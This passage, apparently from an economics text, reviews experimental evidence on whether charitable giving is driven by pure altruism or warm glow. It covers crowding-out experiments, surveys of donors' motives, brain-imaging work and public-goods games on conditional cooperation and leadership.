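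To avoid this problem, they used the dictator game, in which one person divides some money and the other has no say. Some donors started with $18 and their recipients with $2, while others started with $15 and their recipients with $5. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues put the crowding out at 73.7 percent, though the samples were small, with 42 donors in the first group and 46 in the second.

The most common choices were to give nothing and to give enough to leave both people with $10. A donor who wants an equal split gives $8 in the first case and $5 in the second, which is complete crowding out. A donor who gives nothing in the first case can't give less in the second, so a mixture of these two types would produce incomplete crowding out on average even if nobody felt a warm glow. Bolton and Katok analysed separately how many people gave and how much the givers gave, and concluded that crowding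 out was extensive but incomplete.

Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005), in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, used the same two starting divisions but made the recipient a charity of the donor's choice. Some participants learned only how much they and the charity had, while others learned that they had started with $20 and that a tax had moved part of it to the charity. The amounts were the same, but crowding out was zero in the first group and complete in the second.

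A perfect altruist should offset the $3 difference in both versions. The usual formula for pure warm glow also predicts the same response in both, so it doesn't fit the results either. Crumpler and Grossman, in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, explain that people who know about the tax may get a warm glow from having paid it, and so need to give less, while people who don't know about it can get the glow only from a gift. In the notation used here, h would then depend on the gift plus any tax the donor notices. Crowding out would therefore depend partly on what taxpayers know, and few people know which charities their taxes support.

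Andreoni made a similar comparison in his experiment but got a different result. He told one group that every player had to put in at least two tokens, while the ordinary taxed groups saw only a table with the tax built in. Both averaged 3.35 tokens. But he did not call the requirement a tax, and the beneficiaries were fellow players, so the two findings do not directly conflict.

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues list three other laboratory experiments. One repeat of Andreoni's experiment found complete crowding out, another found 96 or 67 percent crowding out depending on the size of the tax, and a third experiment found 90 percent.

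### Gifts that change nothing

A more direct test for warm glow is to see whether people give when their gift won't change how much the charity receives. Crumpler and Grossman gave students $10 each, or $15 in one session, and told them that a charity of their choice would receive the same total whatever they gave. If a student gave $4, the experimenters gave $4 less. Neither a perfect altruist nor an impact philanthropist would then have a reason to give.

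Of the 144 students who made a decision, 102 later showed that they understood this rule. Among those 102, 57 percent gave something, and the average gift was 21 percent of the money they had.

Confusion could explain some of the giving, because the only mistake a confused altruist can make in this experiment is to give. After two sessions, Crumpler and Grossman added a short quiz just before the decision. Understanding improved, and the share of givers among those who understood fell from 77 to 51 percent. This suggests that some earlier gifts were mistakes, even by people who later answered the test question correctly. However, the first two sessions also let people have their names listed as donors in the letter to the charity, so some of the extra giving may have been for prestige. Half of the students still gave after the quiz was added and the name listing was dropped.

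A wish to please the experimenters is harder to rule out. Each dollar a student gave saved them a dollar, so a student who felt kindly towards them had an altruistic reason to give. Students may also have thought that the experimenters hoped for donations, since they handed out $10 and a list of charities. Crumpler and Grossman acknowledge both possibilities, and add that the quiz might have had the opposite effect by suggesting that students were expected to keep the money. Their results cannot separate these effects from warm glow. It would help to repeat the experiment with the saved money going to someone the students had no wish to please.

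Carpenter, Lyford and Zhang (2025), in *A behaviorally validated warm glow questionnaire*, ran a similar test online with 310 Americans, who each had $2 to keep or give. Again, 57 percent gave when the charity's total was fixed. The result doesn't require an experimenter in the room, although online participants may also want to please the researchers who pay them.

The same people also made an ordinary donation decision, in which each dollar they gave was an extra dollar for the charity. They gave an average of 72 cents in this version and 55 cents when the total was fixed. The ratio of the two gifts, about three quarters, doesn't measure the share of giving due to warm glow. Suppose someone has $2 and utility ln x + ln G + ln g, and counts only the money the charity receives in the experiment as G. This person gives $1.33 when the gift adds to the total and $1 when it doesn't, which is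 the same ratio, even though the two motives have equal weight. Either motive alone would lead this person to give $1, so subtracting one gift from the other doesn't show how much is due to each motive.

In *Measuring strength of altruistic motives*, Chan, Knowles and colleagues (2025) gave each of 357 online participants 100 points, worth £1 in total. Participants first chose how much to give to a charity, knowing that it would receive exactly 100 points whatever they chose. They then got a surprise second chance to give, and every point they gave this time went to the charity on top of the 100. By the usual classification, the 36 percent who gave only at the first step are pure warm-glow givers, the 9 percent who gave only at the second are perfect altruists, and the 48 percent who gave at both have both motives. Another 6 percent gave nothing.

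The 36 percent is probably too high. Of the roughly 129 people in that group, 83 gave all 100 points at the first step and so had none left to show any altruism. The second step is also a demanding test, because under the researchers' logarithmic formula, with weights on the three terms that add up to one, a person gives at that step only if the weight on the charity's total is above one half. Someone with a weight of 0.45 on the total and 0.05 on their own gift would count as a pure warm-glow giver.

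The classification also assumes that the first gift uses up the warm glow. In an earlier experiment, 18 people did the first step twice, and none of them gave the second time. This supports the assumption, but the sample is small for a general claim about how warm glow works.

### Measuring crowding out at two levels

All of these crowding-out experiments compared gifts at a single level of giving by others. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues show why one comparison cannot measure the two motives. Suppose a person has $40, others have given $10, and a small tax spent on the cause reduces the person's gift by 80 percent of the tax. Each row of this table describes a person who would respond this way. The weights multiply logarithms and add up to one.

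| Weight on the total | Weight on one's own gift | Weight on money kept | Gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.72 | about $5 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | about $16 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | about $27 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | $32 |

The first person is almost a perfect altruist and the last doesn't care about the total. The size of the gift could help tell them apart, but only if the logarithmic formula is exactly right. Measuring crowding out again when others are giving more provides better evidence and also tests the theory.

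To see why, let X, V and B be the rates at which one more dollar loses value as the money kept, the total and one's own gift increase. When utility is a sum of three separate terms, as it is here, crowding out from a small tax is

(X + V) / (X + V + B)

A perfect altruist has B = 0, so crowding out is 100 percent however much others give. For pure warm glow, others' gifts don't affect V, X or B, so crowding out stays constant at a level below 100 percent. Crowding out falls as others give more only when a person has both motives. Others' gifts raise the total, so V shrinks. The person gives less and keeps more, so B grows and X shrinks. These changes assume that the value of one more dollar falls quickly at first and more slowly later, as it does with logarithmic utility.

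Andreoni built the model to explain why crowding out is incomplete, not why it declines as others give more, so this decline is a test of the model. If crowding out had stayed the same or risen, that would have been evidence against the model.

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues controlled what others gave by creating a separate charity for each participant. They paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a child whose home had had a severe fire. The American Red Cross would give the child books, paid for by a fixed donation from a foundation plus whatever the student chose to give. The students knew that nobody else was buying books for that child. They made their decisions anonymously, though they could give up their anonymity to receive a thank-you from the Red Cross.

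Each student made six decisions, one of which the researchers later carried out. In each decision, the student had $40 or $46, and the foundation gave $4, $10, $28 or $34. To see the effect of a $6 tax spent on books, we can compare a student's gift when the student had $46 and the foundation gave $4 with the same student's gift when the amounts were $40 and $10. Comparing $46 and $28 with $40 and $34 shows the effect of the same tax when the foundation gives more. Other pairs of decisions kept the student's money at $40 and raised the foundation's gift by $6, which shows the effect of $6 from outside.

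| Foundation's gift | Crowding out if the student pays for the increase | Crowding out if the money comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| $4 to $10 | 97% | 64% |
| $28 to $34 | 82% | 42% |

Perfect altruism predicts 100 percent in both rows of the first column. In the second column, it predicts 64 to 68 percent in both rows, because the students would have spent 32 to 36 cents of an extra dollar of their own on books. The results at the low level match these predictions almost exactly, while those at the high level fall short in both columns. If the researchers had tested only one level, whether they accepted perfect altruism would have depended on which level they chose.

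The evidence for the decline is moderate in the first column (p = 0.07) and stronger in the second (p = 0.013). Both columns use the same 85 people and some of the same decisions, so they are not independent confirmations.

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues estimated the weights for an average student, again scaled to add up to one. The weight was 0.594 on the child's books, 0.021 on the student's own gift, and 0.385 on money kept. Warm glow thus made up about 3 percent of the combined weight on the two motives for giving. A stronger warm glow wouldn't fit the near-complete crowding out at the low level. If the students had been just as generous overall but had put equal weight on the two motives, crowding out at that level would have been about 76 percent instead of 97 percent.

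The students' motives varied widely. The researchers classed 37 of the 85 students as perfect altruists, 33 as having both motives and 8 as pure warm-glow givers, and could not estimate weights for the other 7. For the median student, warm glow made up under 3 percent of the weight on giving, but the mean was 21 percent, because a minority cared a lot about their own gift.

These weights are hard to reconcile with Crumpler and Grossman's experiment, in which gifts did not change what the charity received. Someone with the average student's weights would have given about 5 percent of their money there, but participants gave 21 percent on average. The two experiments are closer on how many people feel any warm glow, since about half of the students in the book experiment put some weight on their own gift. The difference in amounts may come from the minority with a strong glow, from a wish to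 please the experimenters, or from the causes themselves. Donors may think more about the recipient's needs when the recipient is a child who has just lost a home than when they see a list of familiar charities.

The book experiment might also overstate perfect altruism. In the theory of impact philanthropy, a donor who cares about the difference their own gift makes can respond to a tax exactly as a perfect altruist does. Students who knew that only they could add to a child's books had good reason to feel that their gift made a difference. We cannot tell from this design whether they would have been just as pleased if someone else had bought the books.

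### Would warm glow be weak at a large charity?

The same weights may produce quite different behaviour at a large charity. The following table uses the average student's weights to calculate how much a person with $40 would give as others give more.

| Already given by others | Gift |
|---|---|
| $4 | $23 |
| $28 | $15 |
| $61.71 | $7 |
| $1,000 | $2.20 |

At $61.71, concern for the total alone no longer justifies giving even the first dollar. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues treat this as roughly the point where the fund becomes "large", meaning that warm glow alone determines how donors respond to further changes.

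The finding that warm glow is weak does not imply that government grants will crowd out most donations to large charities, because warm glow can be a small part of what people value and still be the reason the remaining donors give. If warm glow is weak, though, their gifts will be small unless these donors feel it unusually strongly.

The calculation also depends on what donors think of as the total. Someone giving to the Red Cross may think about its whole budget, in which case $40 is negligible, or about the next family whose house burns down, for whom nobody has bought anything yet. In the second case, a donor to a huge organisation is in much the same position as the students in the experiment, and altruism remains important. The students knew exactly what the child would receive, so the total was clear to them, but most donors never get that information.

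Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues expect the weights to differ between causes. They think their estimates apply better to other humanitarian charities than to, for example, a donor's old university. A graduate may care more about having contributed than about the size of the university's endowment.

### Brain activity during taxes and gifts

In 2007, William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart used a brain scanner to look for the two motives. They gave 19 women $100 each and recorded their brain activity while money moved from their accounts to a food bank. Some transfers were compulsory, like a tax, and others went ahead only if the woman agreed.

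Compulsory transfers to the food bank increased activity in brain areas that also respond to rewards such as money. This fits perfect altruism, because the women had no part in the decision and could only be responding to the food bank's gain. Women with stronger responses to its gains also gave more when they had a choice. Voluntary transfers produced still more activity, as warm glow would predict.

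The second result is harder to interpret than the first. People may enjoy having a choice whatever they are choosing, and they are likely to agree to the transfers they like best. Either could increase brain activity during voluntary transfers even if people get no special pleasure from giving. A difference in brain activity also doesn't translate into the weights a and b, which describe how people trade money for other things. The study is useful evidence that both kinds of satisfaction exist, but it had only 19 participants, all of them women, so it provides little evidence of how strong each kind is relative to the other in other donors.

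### Asking donors about their motives

Experiments with real money are expensive, so researchers would like to learn people's motives by asking them. In a fundraising experiment in *The Shape of Warm Glow*, Carpenter asked people to recall their last donation and say what mattered most to them: the total given by everyone, the amount they gave themselves, or something else. Their answers helped predict who would give for the warm glow.

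Answers to the question tracked giving less closely in the online test with $2 bonuses. Carpenter and colleagues asked a version about a charity that needed a fixed sum, and compared the answers with what people gave when the charity's total was fixed. Choosing "the amount that you personally gave" had a correlation of at most 0.08 with giving, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Saying that one donates because it makes one happy had a correlation of 0.05. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

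Hypothetical choices predicted real gifts much better. When Carpenter and colleagues described the same experiment with an imaginary $100, hypothetical and real gifts had a correlation between 0.5 and 0.65. They also asked people to imagine winning $1,000 in a lottery and having a friend who would reduce a planned donation by whatever amount they gave. Those who said they would give at least $99 gave an average of 81 cents in the real task, and the rest gave an average of 30 cents.

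Part of this agreement may come from a wish to be consistent, since people answered the hypothetical questions a few minutes after making the real choices. The researchers put other questions in between to reduce this effect. The agreement is still a good reason to ask people what they would do, and to be cautious about their explanations of why.

After their two-step task, Chan and colleagues asked participants a version of the same question about their last donation. The total mattered most to 37 percent, their own gift to 23 percent and something else to 40 percent. These shares are very different from those in the task itself, where 9 percent were perfect altruists and 36 percent were warm-glow givers.

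The researchers also calculated the strength of each person's altruism relative to warm glow. They could do this for fewer than half of the participants, because the method fails for people who give nothing or everything. Those who said that the total mattered most scored higher on altruism than those who gave other answers. But they did not score significantly higher than those who said their own gift mattered most (p = 0.15), and a valid question would have to distinguish these two groups. Of the 21 people with the highest possible altruism score, 15 had named the total, so the question may identify extreme altruists better than it ranks everyone else.

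Leaving out people who gave everything also removes a larger share of the women than of the men. In this study, 59 percent of women and 38 percent of men gave away all their points. Chan and colleagues found no difference in motive between the men and women who remained, but this is weak evidence about the motives of the most generous women.

Mayo's *Decomposing Altruism* (2017) used another method and did find a difference between men and women. Mayo gave online participants $1 each and asked how much they would send to a stranger if he multiplied the amount by factors from 0.2 to 5. He attributed the part of the gift that did not change with the multiplier to warm glow and the part that did to altruism. He found both parts, and women's gifts changed less with the multiplier than men's did.

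This method can mistake a perfect altruist for a warm-glow giver. Suppose someone with $1 has utility ln x + ln(μg), where x is the amount kept, g is the amount given, and μ is the multiplier, so the stranger receives μg. The giver cares only about how much the stranger gets, yet gives 50 cents whatever the multiplier is. A larger multiplier makes each cent more effective, but it also leaves the stranger with more already and so less in need of the next cent. With logarithmic utility, the two effects cancel. Women in Mayo's experiment may therefore have cared as much as men about the stranger's gain but felt sooner that the stranger had enough.

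A larger survey, from Japan, has the same difficulty. Yamamura and Ohtake (2026), in *Sleep and redistribution preferences*, analysed answers from about 3,500 people, mainly to see whether those who sleep well accept higher taxes. They asked respondents to imagine that 80 percent of the population earned less than a fifth of the respondent's own income, and that the respondent's taxes went directly to those poorer people. On average, respondents accepted a tax rate of between 8 and 9 percent of income, and 30 percent of them chose 1 percent, the lowest rate on offer.

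In a second question, the poor would receive twice what the respondent paid. About 65 percent of respondents would not change the tax rate, 20 percent wanted a lower one and 10 percent would accept a higher one. In Yamamura and Ohtake's model, an altruist raises the rate when taxes do more good, while someone moved only by warm glow leaves it unchanged, so most respondents would be warm-glow givers. But the model's altruist raises the rate only because the poor also have other income. If respondents thought mainly about what their own taxes would provide, an altruist with logarithmic utility would also leave the rate unchanged, and one with a fixed target for the poor would lower it.

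Yamamura and Ohtake suggest that some respondents chose a lower rate because they had such a target, but this can't explain most of the lower rates. About 40 percent of the people who had chosen 1 percent wanted to pay even less when their taxes did more good, and they make up roughly 12 of the 20 percentage points. They probably wanted to pay nothing all along and used the second question to say so.

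## Laboratory games in which contributors respond to one another

In a public-goods game, several people pay into a shared fund, usually for many rounds, and each can respond to what the others have done. The students who bought books for a single child, by contrast, had no other donors to watch or persuade.

### Giving that starts high and declines

Each of n players receives some tokens and decides how many to put in a common pot. The marginal per capita return, m, is what each player receives for each token in the pot. Experimenters usually set m below 1, so that a player loses money by giving, but above 1/n, so that the group as a whole gains. Players who care only about their own earnings should therefore give nothing. The street where each dollar of lighting is worth 50 cents to each of four neighbours is such a game, with n = 4 and m = 0.5.

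Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, report that players usually start by giving about half of their tokens and give less in later rounds, though some giving typically continues even after 60 rounds. Ashley, Ball and Eckel, in *Motives for Giving*, reanalyzed data from two classic experiments and found that contributions fell by about three percentage points of the endowment per round in both.

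When Andreoni, and later Rachel Croson, announced after the last round that there was time for another game, contributions jumped back up. This counts against the idea that contributions fall because players learn that keeping tokens pays better, since players who had learned this should have gone on keeping them. Selfish players may instead give early to encourage others and stop as the end approaches. If so, people should give more in a fixed group than in one the experimenter reshuffles every round. Croson found this, but Andreoni had found the opposite.

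Anderson and colleagues offer an explanation based on mistakes. If first choices are spread across the whole range and players then drift towards whatever earns them more, while still making errors, average giving will fall and settle somewhere between zero and half the endowment. This gradual drift doesn't explain why giving jumps after a restart. But mistakes do complicate attempts to measure motives, because a player who means to give nothing can only err by giving something.

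### Separating the cost to oneself from the benefit to others

Raising m makes a gift both cheaper for the giver and more valuable to everyone else, so when players give more, it is unclear which change caused it. *Private costs and public benefits* (Goeree, Holt and Laury, 2002) varied the return to the giver and the return to others separately. Each of 32 students received 25 tokens, worth 5 cents apiece if kept. A token in the pot returned 2 or 4 cents to the giver and between 2 and 12 cents to each other member of a group of two or four. Every student made ten decisions without learning the others' choices, which left little room for reciprocity or attempts to influence others. The table shows the average number of tokens they gave.

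| Other people in the group | Return to each of them | Giver gets back 2 cents | Giver gets back 4 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cents | not tested | 6.7 |
| 1 | 4 cents | not tested | 12.4 |
| 1 | 6 cents | 7.7 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 12 cents | not tested | 14.5 |
| 3 | 2 cents | 4.9 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 4 cents | not tested | 10.6 |
| 3 | 6 cents | 10.5 | 14.3 |

The numbers within each column mostly rise with the benefit to others. If people gave purely for warm glow, those numbers would all be the same, because people would respond to the cost of giving but not to what others received. People also gave more in all three comparisons when a token cost them a net 1 cent instead of 3.

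Goeree and colleagues then estimated how much weight players put on each motive. In their model, giving a token instead of keeping it is worth

own return + s × (total return to the others) + b − 5 cents

where s is the weight on other people's earnings and b is the warm glow. They put s at 0.10, which means that the average player would give up 10 cents to provide others with a dollar. When they allowed for both motives, b came out slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A player with s = 0.10 and b = 0 is a perfect altruist in the sense used here, though a weak one.

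These estimates depend on how the model represents mistakes. The model makes the probability of giving x tokens proportional to exp(U(x)/μ), where U(x) is the value of that choice to the player and μ is the error rate. Players are therefore less likely to make mistakes that lose them more value, but a very high μ makes all choices nearly equally likely. With the estimated μ of 19 cents, a player with no interest in anyone else would still give about 9.6 of the 25 tokens when each cost 1 cent. Concern for others raises the prediction to 14.8 tokens in the last row of the table, close to the actual 14.3, so even in that row mistakes account for more of the predicted giving than altruism does.

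The finding of no warm glow is less secure than the finding of altruism. In this model, players who are indifferent between giving and keeping choose at random, so they give half of their tokens on average. Warm glow is whatever raises giving above half after accounting for the cost of giving and concern for others. If confused or indifferent players tend to keep their money instead, the model understates warm glow. The evidence for altruism doesn't have this weakness, because it comes from how giving changes with the benefit to others. But the students saw all ten decisions on one handout, and the differences between the decisions may have suggested that sensible answers would differ too.

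The students also differed widely from one another. Three of the 32 gave nothing in any of the ten decisions, and estimates of s for the rest ranged from about −0.5 to almost 0.5.

Students gave more when the same total benefit went to one person than when three people shared it. When a token produced 12 cents for others, for example, they gave 14.5 tokens if one person received it all and 10.6 if three people got 4 cents each. A perfect altruist who added up other people's gains would give the same in both cases. Concern for others seems to grow more slowly than the number of people who benefit, which weakens the prediction that altruists will give much more in a larger group.

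### Why an earlier experiment found the reverse

In 1997, Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey had reached the opposite conclusion, finding a small warm glow and no perfect altruism. According to Anderson and colleagues, players in groups of four privately learned what a token was worth to them if they kept it, from 1 to 20 units. A token in the pot was worth 3, 6, 10 or 15 units to every member of the group, and everyone knew the amount. Palfrey and Prisbrey estimated an average warm glow of 2.2 units per token, or about 3.6 cents.

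A player with this warm glow gives a token whenever keeping it is worth no more than V + 2.2. Anderson and colleagues compared this rule with their estimate from other experiments, a weight of 0.067 on other people's earnings and no warm glow. With three other players, that weight makes a gift worth about 1.2 × V to the giver.

| V | Highest kept value at which a warm-glow giver gives | Highest kept value at which a perfect altruist gives |
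|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 12 |
| 15 | 17.2 | 18 |

Tokens had whole-number values, so the two rules clearly disagree at only three of the 80 possible combinations: kept values of 4 and 5 when V is 3, and a kept value of 8 when V is 6. In each case, giving costs the player at most 2 units, or about 3 cents. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is "more illusory than real".

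Altruism and warm glow probably produce much the same behaviour in four-person groups playing for small stakes, but they diverge as the group grows. In a group of forty with V = 10, the warm-glow giver would still keep any token worth more than 12.2, whereas the altruist would give up tokens worth as much as 36. Palfrey and Prisbrey did not vary group size, so their experiment could not show this difference.

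The estimate of 0.067 comes from experiments by Mark Isaac, James Walker and colleagues that varied group size. With m = 0.3, average giving in the later rounds rose from 6 percent of the endowment in groups of four to 23 percent in groups of ten and 58 percent in groups of forty. Under Anderson and colleagues' estimate, a player in a group of four values giving a dollar 64 cents less than keeping it. The gap falls to 52 cents in a group of ten, and in a group of forty giving the dollar is worth 8 cents more than keeping it. A constant warm glow would add the same value to each dollar given, whatever the number of players.

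This seems to contradict the theory that perfect altruists give less as a group grows. But in this game each token contributed is worth 0.3 to every player, however many players there are, so a gift does more good in a larger group. The value of an additional token also doesn't fall as the pot fills.

Three results weaken the case for perfect altruism in these data. The effect of group size disappeared when m was 0.75, and so did the evidence of altruism. When Anderson and colleagues included both motives, the two estimates had a correlation of −0.98, so the data could barely separate one motive from the other. Ashley and colleagues reanalysed some of the same data, controlling for each player's earlier contributions, and found slightly lower giving in groups of ten than in groups of four.

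Players in these experiments also stayed in the same group from round to round, so they may have given in the hope that others would give too. With m = 0.3, four people who each give a token get back 1.2 tokens each. Four givers are everyone in a group of four, but only one person in ten in a group of forty. The hope of finding enough partners could therefore produce the group-size effect without altruism. Goeree and colleagues avoided this problem by using one-off decisions, so their experiment is better evidence that players care about what others receive.

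### What players do when others give more

In the standard game, other people's gifts do not change what one's own gift costs or how much good it does. Perfect altruists and pure warm-glow givers should therefore not adjust their gifts in response to what others give. If each additional token in the pot were worth less than the last, perfect altruists would give less when others gave more.

Many people instead give more when others give more. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr introduced a way to measure this in 2001. Four players have 20 tokens each, and m, the return to each player from a contributed token, is 0.4. Three players give first, and the fourth gives after learning their average. Everyone fills in a table of what they would give as the fourth player for each possible average from 0 to 20. The fourth player is then chosen at random, so any entry could cost the person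 who made it real money.

*The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) compares three studies of how contributors respond to one another with a new experiment on 148 people. Between 50 and 71 percent of the participants in each study were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Between 15 and 30 percent were free riders, who gave nothing regardless of the others' average contribution.

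Most conditional cooperators do not fully match what others give, and this alone could cause giving to decline. Suppose everyone gives 80 percent of the previous round's average. If they start at 10 tokens, they give 3.3 in the sixth round, even though nobody has become less generous or made a mistake. A restart could raise contributions again if players expect one another to start over.

Ashley and colleagues looked for such responses in the round-by-round data from their two classic experiments. Players who had given more than the rest of their group tended to cut their next contribution by about 60 percent of the difference, but those who had given less did not raise theirs. Perfect altruism, warm glow and a simple wish to match others all fail to predict this pattern. Ashley and colleagues favour inequality aversion, the theory that people dislike earning less than others and, to a lesser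 degree, dislike earning more.

But a mixture of types could produce the same pattern. Players who give more than average are often conditional cooperators, who cut back, while those who give less include the free riders, who keep giving the same amount. Ashley and colleagues allowed for differences in players' usual level of giving, but not in how they respond to others. They also found much the same response in the experiment that reshuffled the groups every round. Players in that experiment could not reduce the gap with last round's partners by cutting back, so some of the cuts probably reflect lower expectations of the next group.

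Fallucchi and colleagues tested inequality aversion more directly. They added three games in which the first few tokens a player gives increase that player's own earnings. In one, a player earns the most by giving exactly 7 tokens, whatever the others do. A player who gives 3 because the others averaged 3 therefore earns less than they would by giving 7, and everyone else earns less too.

About a quarter of the participants were strong conditional cooperators, who matched others almost token for token in the standard game. In the new game, they typically gave 7 tokens when others averaged less than 7, and matched the average when it was higher. Confused people following a rule of thumb would have matched low averages too, as would people who disliked unequal earnings enough to match high ones. Warm glow could explain the pattern only if it happened to begin at exactly 7 tokens for many people.

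Fallucchi and colleagues propose that these players are following a social norm. In their model, a player who gives g when the others average ḡ suffers a psychological loss of ρ(ḡ − g)² if g is below ḡ, and none otherwise. In the standard game, each token given costs the player a net 0.6, so the player does best by giving 0.3/ρ tokens less than the average, or nothing if the average is lower than that. Players with ρ above about 0.6 match the average once they round to whole tokens. A player with ρ = 0.03, roughly the highest value that Fallucchi and colleagues find for weak conditional cooperators, gives 10 tokens less than the average.

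Like warm glow, this motive concerns a person's own gift rather than what the gift achieves. But its strength depends on what others give, so contributions last only while others keep giving. It also doesn't determine how much people give when they don't know the others' average contribution. In that situation, strong conditional cooperators gave 6.1 tokens in this experiment and 10.2 in the three earlier studies, even though they were about equally willing to match others' contributions.

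### Leaders who hold back and followers who punish them

Conditional cooperation gives the first contributor some influence, but followers do not always copy the leader. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, by Simon Gächter and colleagues, tested the theory that a leader can exploit followers by giving little. Each player had 17 tokens. Acting alone, a keen player would earn most by giving 15, and a lukewarm one by giving 6. If both care only about their own earnings, a keen player who goes first should give nothing and leave the lukewarm one to give 6. If they choose at the same time, the keen player should give 15.

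Pairs gave an average of 10.2 tokens when the keen player went first and 14.3 when both players chose at the same time. The theory predicted this drop, but the actual drop was less than half the predicted size. Keen players also earned less when they went first, averaging 1,203 points a game compared with 1,289 when both chose at the same time. The theory predicted that they would average 1,340 by going first.

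They fell short partly because some followers gave up their own earnings to punish a stingy leader. About two thirds of the punishments came after a first gift of 0 to 2 tokens. Followers were less willing to reward generosity. When the experimenters made a keen player go first in another version, that player could not gain by holding back, because a lukewarm player acting alone would put in only 2 tokens. Most of these keen leaders provided nearly all of the public good, and the followers let them. In most of the other games with a leader, punishment became more common over the 15 rounds and reward less common. Leaders may therefore lose a follower's contribution by giving almost nothing, but gain little extra by giving a lot.

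### Leaders who know something

A leader's gift has much more influence when it carries information. In *After you* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2005), each of two players could keep 40 pence or give it up to produce a return for both. The return to each was 0, 30 or 60 pence, and only one player knew which. When the informed player went first, the other gave 85 percent of the time after a gift and 4 percent after a refusal. That difference of 81 percentage points occurred when the players voted on the order of play. The difference was 73 points when the experimenters imposed the order.

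This changed which choice earned the leader more. At a return of 30 pence, giving alone loses the leader 10 pence, but if it also makes the follower 81 percentage points more likely to give, the leader gains another 24 pence on average. In the notation used for influence, a = 0.75 and r = 0.81, so a(1 + r) is about 1.36, which exceeds the cost of 1. Informed players gave 80 percent of the time at this return when the follower could see their choice, but only 7 percent when the follower could not. The leader's own earnings can explain the higher rate without altruism or warm glow.

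Players seemed to understand the advantage. Before each round, they voted on whether to reveal the informed player's choice, and 81 percent of pairs agreed to reveal it. Almost every uninformed player wanted to see the choice, while informed players voted to hide it 18 percent of the time.

The same researchers had found earlier that announcing the first gift made little difference when both players knew the return. This suggests that followers copied the leader because they took the first gift as a signal of the return, rather than out of gratitude. The leader's influence could last in this experiment because a new return was drawn at random every round. Potters and colleagues note that some other experiments have found stronger signs of reciprocity.

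### Leading when the return is high or low

Cartwright and Lovett (2013), in *Leadership and conditional cooperation in public good games*, examined leaders who had no special information. They asked 96 students how many of 20 tokens they would give as a leader and as a follower at three levels of m. The table covers the version in which one leader goes first and three followers then choose. The last column combines their figures to estimate what a leader gets back, counting what followers add and assuming that only the conditional cooperators respond to the leader.

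| m | Average gift as leader | Share of followers who are conditional cooperators | What they add per token from the leader | Leader's return per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 48% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 63% | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 8.5 | 54% | 0.70 | 1.70 |

Followers behaved about the same at every return, whereas leaders gave more than twice as much at the highest return as at the lowest. Total giving therefore depended heavily on the leader. At m = 0.8, even a selfish leader would have done best by giving all 20 tokens, yet free riders gave only 3.3 as leaders, compared with 9.3 for conditional cooperators. Other experiments suggest this is because cooperative people expect more cooperation from others and are better at predicting it.

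At m = 0.4, a selfish leader loses only 12 percent of each token given, so a slight warm glow or a little concern for the others would be enough to justify the gift. Motives that look negligible when measured alone can therefore matter a good deal when other group members respond.

Fallucchi and colleagues describe strong conditional cooperators as matching others only when it makes the group better off. At m = 0.2, a token produces only 0.8 tokens' worth of benefit for four people, so every gift makes the group poorer, yet nearly half of Cartwright and Lovett's followers still gave more when the leader did. The two findings are compatible because a gift at m = 0.2 still benefits the other players, while the low gifts that Fallucchi and colleagues' players avoided would have hurt everyone. Conditional cooperators seem to avoid choices that benefit nobody, but many will repay a favour even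 when they lose more than the others gain.

### Not knowing who has already given

Gallice and Monzón theorize that selfish people will give in turn if none of them knows their place in the sequence. Anwar and Georgalos (2024), in *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game*, tested this on 96 students in groups of four, who each gave everything or nothing. Some students saw only the previous person's choice, others saw the previous two choices, and a third set saw the previous two and also knew their own position.

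About a quarter of the students behaved as the theory predicts. Most of the rest were conditional cooperators, some gave whatever their position, and very few always refused. Giving was highest when students did not know their position and saw only one earlier choice, which is also the arrangement most favourable to giving in the theory.

The conditional cooperators made giving more robust than it would be among the theory's selfish players. Anwar and Georgalos define them as people who give when they go first and, when they go later, give if at least one of the people whose choices they can see has given. After seeing one person give and another refuse, a conditional cooperator gives, but a selfish player following Gallice and Monzón's rule does not. One free rider therefore need not end the giving if the players around them are conditional cooperators.

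### High and low paths in Honduran villages

Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, ran the game with 2,591 people in 134 villages in Honduras. Participants played in fixed, anonymous groups of five for ten rounds, with up to 12 lempiras each per round. A session paid between $3.75 and $11.09, in a region where people earn about $2 a day.

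Contributions soon split into a high path and a low one, and the two rarely converged. When about 60 percent of the players gave more than the average in the first few rounds, contributions were very likely to end high. Contributions dropped from the high path to the low one more often than they rose from low to high.

When most players in a group are generous early on, later giving may reflect their own generosity rather than their influence on one another. Most of the variation that the researchers could not otherwise explain was between individuals rather than between villages. To isolate influence, they used nearly random differences in group membership. They estimated that a player's giving moved almost one for one with what the rest of the group had given in the previous round, but hardly moved with what the others gave in the same round, which players couldn't see.

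An effect of that size would give each player a lot of influence. If one person gives an extra lempira, the average that each of the other four sees rises by a quarter of a lempira. If they respond one for one, they will together give another lempira in the next round, so r = 1 after a single round. The warm-glow altruist with a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, who needs r to be at least 1, would just be willing to give at a cost of 1. Similarly, if one person gave less, the others would give less in response.

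This estimate is hard to reconcile with Ashley and colleagues' finding that players below the average do not raise their contributions. The studies differed in their stakes, participants and statistical methods, any of which could explain the gap. Exact one-for-one matching would also keep a group's giving steady. If people match slightly less than fully, giving will drift down, which would fit the greater number of falls in giving.

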